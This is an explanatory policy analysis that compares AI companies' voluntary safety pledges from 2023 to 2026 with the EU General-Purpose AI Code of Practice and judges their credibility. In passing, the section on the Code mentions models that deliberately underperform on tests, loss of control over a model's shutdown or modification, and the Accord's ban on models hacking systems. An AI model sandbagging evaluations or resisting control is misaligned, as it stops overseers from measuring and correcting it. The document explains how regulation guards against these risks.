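# Voluntary AI safety commitments and the EU Code of Practice: does signing make the promises credible?

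## The promises, the Code and what makes a promise credible

In 2023 and 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models made public safety promises to the White House, the G7 group of large economies, and the governments that hosted AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises. Since July 2025, many of them have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, a law that carries fines. Regulators, customers and citizens deciding whether to rely on these companies' promises therefore need to judge how much credibility signing the Code adds.

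### Models and providers

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

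The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company does not have to be based in Europe. A business that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is unusual.

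Heavier duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first figure. The Code's drafters expected the heavier duties to reach 5 to 15 providers at any one time, as Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, explained in a policy brief written with Lisa Soder. (Prović works at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.)

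### Why promises came before laws

Seven companies agreed to the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. The Biden administration announced the same day that it was still drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When eight more companies joined that September, the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

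Observers outside government also treated the promises as a stopgap. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the White House commitments but wrote that they had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, made the same point about the Seoul commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

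There was also a technical reason for delay. Prović writes that when technology moves fast, detailed rules can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU therefore paired a broadly worded law with a more detailed code. Europe's standards bodies would normally supply such detail, but they can take years, whereas the Code took eleven months.

| Date | Event |
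|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments; the number later reaches 16 |
| Autumn 2023 | The G7 issues its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers; the Bletchley summit takes place in early November |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments; the number later reaches 20 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
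| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties begin to apply to providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith during a grace period from August 2025 to August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement then began on schedule. Later that month, the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amendment that postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems did not change the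 date when this enforcement began.

### One promise in three forms

A pledge is a public statement of what a company intends to do, while a law binds everyone within its scope. A code of practice falls between the two. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it describes how to comply with a law they must obey either way. The promise to test models before release exists in all three forms.

The testing pledge in the White House commitments is one sentence long. The companies promise "internal and external security testing" of their systems before release, carried out in part by independent experts. Each company decides which tests to run, which experts to use, and how bad a result would have to be to delay a launch.

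*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the promise as a procedure. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places a model with systemic risk on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The analysis must include "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour. During development, the signatory also runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as after a given amount of training. It may go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and before release it must explain that judgement to the AI Office in a Model Report.

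The legal duty is much shorter, and it applies equally to providers that have signed nothing. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The duty does not specify particular tests or a deadline for completing them. The Code supplies the timing and much of the method, but providers may show compliance by other adequate means, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The legal duty is therefore the most binding form of the commitment but also the least detailed, and much of the Code's value lies in adding detail to it.

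### Four tests of a credible promise

A promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company. To judge this, it helps to ask whether the promise is specific, whether outsiders can see if the company keeps it, whether breaking it has consequences for the company, and whether the company can rewrite it or withdraw.

Specificity matters because nobody can break a promise that has no definite content. Almost any testing would satisfy the White House wording. The Code is more specific, but it uses words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given set of tests meets the standard.

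A regulator may know whether a company is keeping its word when the public does not. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit; the full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Code gives the AI Office considerably more information. Signatories must send it their unredacted safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and the levels they will not accept, within five business days of confirming them.

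An early case shows how much it helps to make a promise to a specific body. At Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The lapse could come to light because the institute was expecting the access. It led to some bad press, but the pledge provided for no further consequences.

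A promise is more credible when the company would lose something by breaking it. A company that breaks a pledge risks its reputation, and the harm depends on whether customers, staff or governments care. Breaches of the AI Act can bring fines, but these deter less if the regulator seldom imposes them. The AI Office treats informal technical dialogue as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

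The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Under the Code, a signatory may also revise its safety framework, but it must record how and why in a changelog, send the new version to the AI Office and keep the framework state of the art. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. Even so, the company itself drafts the risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, although having to justify them is a real constraint. A company that stopped relying on the Code would escape the Code's procedures but would still have the underlying legal duty.

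### Costly signals

Economists and political scientists have long studied how anyone can believe a promise from a party with a motive to bluff. Their best-known answer is the costly signal, an action that a sincere party is willing to take and an insincere one would rather avoid. A long warranty is an example. It costs little to a manufacturer whose machines rarely fail and a great deal to one whose machines often do, so a buyer can learn something about the machine from the offer alone. The buyer learns nothing from a free assurance, since either manufacturer can give one.

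*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways political leaders can send costly signals. They can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them later if they back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in October 2023.

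| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Installment | Later, whether or not anyone challenges it | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At the outset, but it can recover the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

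A pledge to test models is thus a case of tied hands. The company gives up nothing when it makes the pledge, so the pledge works as a signal only to the extent that someone will penalize a breach. The Code adds something closer to installments, because Model Reports and framework assessments require work year after year. Quek points out that installments may need a hand-tying mechanism to back them up if the sender can quietly stop making them. For the Code, that mechanism would have to be enforcement.

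Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a costless one, and only high costs raised credibility. Reducible costs, by contrast, raised credibility even when they were low. The experiments dealt with international politics and measured what observers believe, not what senders later do. They still give some reason to doubt that a small cost alone makes a signature more convincing.

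### Does signing change conduct or reveal it?

Companies chose whether to sign the Code, which makes it hard to tell whether signing changes their behaviour. Of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, eight appear as full signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and the other seven, including Meta and Samsung, are not on the list. If the signatories turn out to test their models more carefully than the rest, this may be because signing made them more careful or because the companies willing to sign were already careful.

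Scholars of international law have studied this problem in treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether they do so because the commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Von Stein studied one article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty and attributed compliance mostly to those prior conditions. The study re-examined earlier work by Beth Simmons, who replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They objected to the statistical method and argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other.

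An example with invented figures shows how both can happen. Three companies are considering whether to sign a promise to test their models. A reputation for safety is worth €10 million to each. Company A would run the tests anyway, so keeping the promise costs it nothing extra. Company B would not run them otherwise, and they would cost it €4 million. The tests would delay Company C's launch and cost it €30 million. The fine for a breach is €100 million.

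If a company that breaks the promise has a 5% chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is €5 million. This is less than the €10 million gain from signing, so all three companies sign. A and B keep the promise, B because keeping it costs €4 million, which is less than the expected penalty. C breaks it. Signing has changed B's conduct, but an outsider cannot tell from the three signatures which company is C. If the chance of paying the fine rises to 20%, the expected penalty is €20 million and C does not sign, because it would lose by signing whether or not it kept the promise. Signing now changes B's conduct and also screens out C. In general, if *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine, *B* the benefit of signing and *c* the cost of keeping the promise, a signatory has reason to keep the promise when *c* < *pF*, and signing screens out companies that would break it only when *pF*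 > *B*.

The Code differs from this example because the Act requires testing from any provider on the EU market, whether or not it signs, so Company C could not avoid testing by not signing. Signing the Code therefore commits a company to less extra work, and is probably less informative, than signing a promise that binds only those who make it.

Whether signing the Code changes what a company will do is a separate question from whether it reveals what the company was already ready to do. To show a change, researchers would compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare it with a similar company that did not sign. Evidence of readiness would come from what the company was already doing before it signed. If a signature only reveals that testing suited a company in 2025, it offers little protection once testing stops suiting it. A company constrained by its signature should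 keep testing even then, as long as it expects to lose more than it gains from a breach.

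## What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Whether a company has kept a promise depends first on what it promised to do, for which models, and until when. The White House, Bletchley, G7 and Seoul texts cover much the same subjects, but they differ more in scope and in how far each company may decide what counts as keeping its promises.

### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the July commitments, with eight promises grouped under safety, security and trust.

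| Promise | What the text specifies |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), with inside and outside testers | Attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Set up or join a forum that develops shared standards |
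| 3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Access only for staff who need it, a programme to detect insider threats, secure storage |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes |
| 5. Let users tell whether audio or images come from AI | Watermarks or records of origin, and tools to check them |
| 6. Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | A public report for each significant new release, including safety evaluations |
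| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Support for trust and safety teams, privacy and the protection of children |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Work on climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support for education and training |

Some of these promises are easy to check, such as running a bounty programme. The seventh is so vague that it is hard to break: companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company that employs such a team could claim to do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no criteria in the text that could settle whether a company had done enough. They also note that only the sixth promise commits companies to publishing evidence of what they do.

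The fifth promise applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed a watermark, and it sets no date for developing one. A company that is still working on its watermark can therefore release new image generators without breaking the promise. The first promise covers "major public releases", so it does not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

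Where the July promises mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. As CNAS (2023) pointed out, a new model that only equalled GPT-4 would fall outside these promises, and narrower systems probably would too.

That scope would have made little sense for most of the companies that joined in September, because a company whose models never caught up with GPT-4 could have released a new one every month without having to red-team it or report on it. The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore set each company's threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A company's next flagship would normally exceed that threshold, but a smaller, cheaper model would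 not, however many people used it.

Both the July and September texts depend on the word "current", which neither defines. If it means current when the promise was made, nearly every large model released since then is in scope. If it means current when each model is released, the July text covers only a model that becomes the best in the industry, and would not cover a rival's second-best model released a week later. The September document also names no companies, so it is unclear whether the new scope applies to the first seven.

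The September commitments were looser in other ways too. Companies now promised red-teaming and information sharing only in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies negotiate their contracts, unlike the laws that bind them, and a confidentiality clause could limit what they share. The list of risks that testers should examine now applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier makes sense for an image generator, which is unlikely to help anyone make a chemical weapon. It is awkward for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows which dangerous capabilities the model has until someone tests for them.

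The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations cover substantially the same issues. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put this more strongly in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), writing that the commitments "will remain in effect" until then.

### Bletchley and the role of governments

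The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced two undertakings from companies. Before the summit, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested nine areas to cover, including model evaluations, security and controls on training data. Companies that responded described their practices in their own terms and did not have to meet a common minimum.

At the summit, governments and developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models, both before and after release. This went beyond the White House commitments, under which each company chooses its own outside experts. But the agreement did not specify how much access a government would get, how long before a release it would get it, or what would happen if the results were bad. A company that had not yet given governments access to its models by the following spring could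 still say it was working towards it.

### The G7 code and its reporting scheme

The G7 issued its Hiroshima code in the same week as the Bletchley summit. Under its 11 actions, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release. They should also report publicly on capabilities and limitations, share information and report incidents, publish their policies for governing risk, invest in security, and label AI-generated content where technically feasible. The last four actions concern research on risks, using AI for global problems such as climate and health, international technical standards, and protections for personal data and intellectual property. About two thirds of the code repeats the White House list. The main additions are incident reporting, published risk policies, technical standards and data protection.

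The G7 addressed the Hiroshima code to every organisation that develops advanced AI. Companies do not sign it, so there is no official list of those that accept it. A company can endorse the code in a press release, follow it without saying so, or ignore it.

A reporting scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, partly fills this gap. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the scheme on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that at least 13 companies had said they would take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 were Japanese, which fits the code's origin under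 Japan's G7 presidency.

A participating company fills in a questionnaire based on the 11 actions, with questions on topics such as how it identifies risks, secures its information and authenticates content. The OECD publishes the full answers under the company's name and invites the company to update them every year. Outsiders can then compare companies' answers and see where a company has given little detail.

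The scheme does not establish whether companies' answers are true or their practices good enough. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company is not an endorsement or certification. Taking part also does not show that a company complies with any other framework, which would include the EU's Code.

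Participation has also grown slowly. The first 19 companies' responses appeared in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 organisations with published reports in May 2026. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and encouraged organisations to respond by 1 September to be included in its next review.

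### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI from the United States. In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported four additions: Nvidia, Magic AI, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. Ten countries and the EU adopted a separate text, the Seoul Declaration, at the same summit. It appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

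Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest promise for an outsider to check, because no other pledge from 2023 or 2024 required a particular document by a particular date. Some companies had less to do than others. OpenAI's vice president Anna Makanju noted in the UK government's press release that the company had already adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before the pledge. Four companies joined only days before the deadline and could hardly have met it unless they were already working on a framework.

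The companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item. Through this list, seven companies that had made no promise to the White House took on the same subjects, but without the details on what to test for or how to store model weights. The new material is in commitments I to VIII, which AGORA reproduces in full.

Commitment I requires a company to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, "as appropriate", tests by outside evaluators and governments.

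Under commitment II, the company sets risk thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. It checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. It must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The company can define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, or the safeguards and setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

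Commitment III requires the company to describe how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Under commitment IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under commitment V, the company promises to keep investing in its ability to carry out the first four.

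The promise to halt in Commitment IV is the strongest in any of these texts. It ties the decision to release a model to the result of its assessment, whereas none of the eight White House promises would stop a company from publishing alarming test results and releasing the model anyway. Commitment IV also covers development, so a company could have to stop work on an unreleased model.

The last three commitments concern accountability. In commitment VI, companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for the first five, and to keep their internal governance under review. In commitment VII, they promise to disclose publicly how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should share the details they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".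 In commitment VIII, they promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models, their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks.

Several words in the text leave decisions to the company:

| Wording | Where it appears | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier AI" | Definitions, so all eight commitments | Whether its models are advanced enough for the text to apply |
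| "severe" | II | Which harms need a threshold |
| "adequately mitigated" | II | When its safeguards are good enough |
| "as appropriate" | I, II and VII | Whether to assess risks during training, use outside tests, or consult its government |
| "only if they assess" | IV | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| "disproportionate to the societal benefit" | VII | Which commercial information to keep from the public |
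| "how, if at all" | VIII | Whether outsiders have any part in the process |

There are good reasons for some of this freedom. Detailed results from a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, so the exception for disclosures that increase risk is hard to do without. The exception for commercial information is harder to defend, because a company weighs its own interest against society's and nobody reviews its decision. Sharing the information with a home government may compensate for this. But the text defines that as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, so the UK and South Korea, which secured the promises, have no special claim to information from a Chinese or American developer.

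The definition of frontier AI may matter more than any of the exceptions. It covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that trails the leaders could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to anything it makes. The definition resembles the White House scope of July 2023, which the Biden administration reworded eight months before Seoul.

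A company could comply with Commitment IV while doing little. Suppose it sets its biological threshold at a model that can guide a complete novice through every step of making a pandemic virus, with no other help. This threshold is specific and testable, but it is so high that a model might greatly help a trained biologist without reaching it. The company runs a short test, assesses the remaining risk as below the threshold and releases the model. It can truthfully claim to have kept its promise to halt, because the condition for halting never arose. Governments might have spotted the problem if consulted, but the company needs to seek their input only "as appropriate", and they cannot reject the threshold.

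Commitment VIII is even easier to satisfy. A company could provide the required explanation by publishing one sentence stating that no outsider takes part in assessing its models. A company that gave independent testers early access to every model and published their findings would also comply but, unlike the first, would give the public a reason to trust its results.

The weakness of the Seoul text is that each company sets its own risk thresholds. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The published safety frameworks are more useful for that purpose than the pledge itself, because a company that writes down a demanding threshold gives outsiders a specific standard to hold it to.

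### Which promises still stand

No government or company has formally withdrawn the White House commitments as a whole. President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. The documents are now on an archived website. The clause on duration does not specify whose regulations would end the promises, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act has already done so by covering many of the same issues. But the promises probably survive at least in the United States, since the Biden administration presented them as a step towards American legislation.

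The Seoul commitments have no end date, and the UK government's page for them is still online. The G7 code remains in use through the OECD's reports. In November 2026, companies and governments cited the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process as groundwork for a new declaration in Paris, so they evidently did not regard either as obsolete.

### The pledges of 2026

The year's first new pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, came from India's AI summit in February. The two commitments have little to do with severe risks, although Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as safety commitments. In the first, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. India's technology ministry wanted these as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government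 Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second is to strengthen the evaluation of models in different languages and contexts. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, took part alongside global companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to the earlier safety pledges. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

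The Accord has four layers, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the problems get fixed.

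The White House commitments of 2023 already covered the cyber, biological and chemical risks in the Accord's first layer. The layers of checking are new. In 2023, companies promised that outside experts would attack their models, whereas now they promise that an outsider will assess whether their internal controls work and that part of the board will see the findings. However, the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on their central point, because its four layers include no risk threshold and no promise to halt.

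Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, gives no federal agency the task of supervising compliance and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. It also had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to several:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
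| 31 January 2027 | Adopt a minimum standard that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and wait indefinitely for a result. The White House's wording in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* confirms that the board meeting is only an aim.

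The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is broader and includes more qualifications. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, much as they did in 2023. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That goes beyond the White House commitments, whose testing promise covered only public releases. It differs from the Seoul promise to halt because a company could build a way to shut down a model without promising to use it.

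The promise on outside evaluation is much more cautious. Developers support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows little outside testing could cite its existing practice as a reason to continue. The Call also contains a firmer-sounding promise of "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities have established or recognised, so how much it requires depends on what each country has done.

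Two published versions of the Paris declaration list different participants. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The wording also differs slightly, with only the Dutch version including verification among the areas that need immediate results. The Canadian page states that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

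Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord, while Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere signed only the Paris Call. All nine had made the Seoul commitments.

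## Matching each promise to a measure in the Code

The Code's safety and security chapter covers nearly everything companies promised at Seoul, usually in more detail. It covers less of the White House list and requires companies to tell the public less than either pledge did.

### How the safety and security chapter works

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It has ten numbered commitments, each divided into measures. The first seven form a rough cycle, which a signatory completes before releasing a model and repeats when the model or its use changes materially.

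Commitment 1 is to write a safety framework, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The signatory must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Under Commitment 2, the signatory identifies the risks its model poses. It must always examine four of them:

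- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A signatory must also list other possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

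Commitment 3 covers analysis. The signatory gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and expert opinion, and tests the model. It then maps the steps by which the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are among the most detailed in the chapter. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The chapter says 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that already counts as safe or the signatory could not find any despite searching early. After release, the signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the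 fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

Under Commitment 4, the signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable, and Commitments 5 and 6 cover the safeguards that keep them acceptable. Safety measures under Commitment 5 can include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse requests, or opening access in stages, and they must withstand attempts to get around them. Commitment 6 protects the model's weights from theft. The signatory names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million trying to steal them. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

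Commitment 7 requires the signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The report contains the signatory's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, its test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the signatory normally updates the report every six months. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim version with its main reasons. The AI Office may therefore receive much of the evidence only after the public has started using the model.

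The last three commitments support this cycle. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring how they are managed, and checking that the whole arrangement works. One way to comply includes giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Companies may still be unsure what this commitment requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, contains a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification.

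Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Commitment 10 covers record-keeping and publication.

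### The promises side by side

The ratings below compare only what the texts require, not what happens to a company that breaks them. Some promises have two rows because the Code is stricter on one part of the promise than on another.

| Promise | Closest part of the Code | The Code is | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul I: assess risks throughout a model's life | Measures 1.2 and 3.1 to 3.5, Appendix 3 | Stricter | Outside testing is the default, and the tests must meet set standards |
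| Seoul II: set risk thresholds | Measures 1.1 and 4.1 | Stricter | The company must justify its thresholds and add a safety margin |
| Seoul II: seek outside input on thresholds | Measure 1.1 | Weaker | The company only describes whether outsiders influence its decisions |
| Seoul III: describe safeguards | Measures 1.1, 5.1 and 6.2 | Stricter | Safeguards must match each level of risk and resist attack |
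| Seoul IV: halt if risks are too high | Measure 4.2 | Stricter | It also covers withdrawal, recall and risks that are about to become unacceptable |
| Seoul V: keep investing in risk management | Measures 1.3 and 8.2 | Equal | There is no promise to fund new methods, but the framework must stay state of the art |
| Seoul VI: assign roles and resources | Measures 8.1 and 8.2 | Stricter | It names four responsibilities and the levels of the company that should hold them |
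| Seoul VII: be transparent to the public | Measure 10.2 | Weaker | The company publishes only summaries, and only where necessary |
| Seoul VII: share more with governments | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Stricter | The AI Office receives full documents by a deadline |
| Seoul VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Measures 1.1, 7.2 and 7.4 | Stricter | A company that used no outside evaluator must justify this |
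| White House 1: test for dangerous capabilities | Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 | Stricter | It sets standards for methods, staff and time |
| White House 1: test for bias and discrimination | Measure 2.1, Appendix 1.1 | Weaker | Testing depends on whether the company finds a systemic risk |
| White House 2: share information on risks | Commitments 7 and 9 | Weaker | Companies must inform the AI Office but not one another |
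| White House 3: protect model weights | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 | Stricter | It lists specific protections, such as encryption and background checks |
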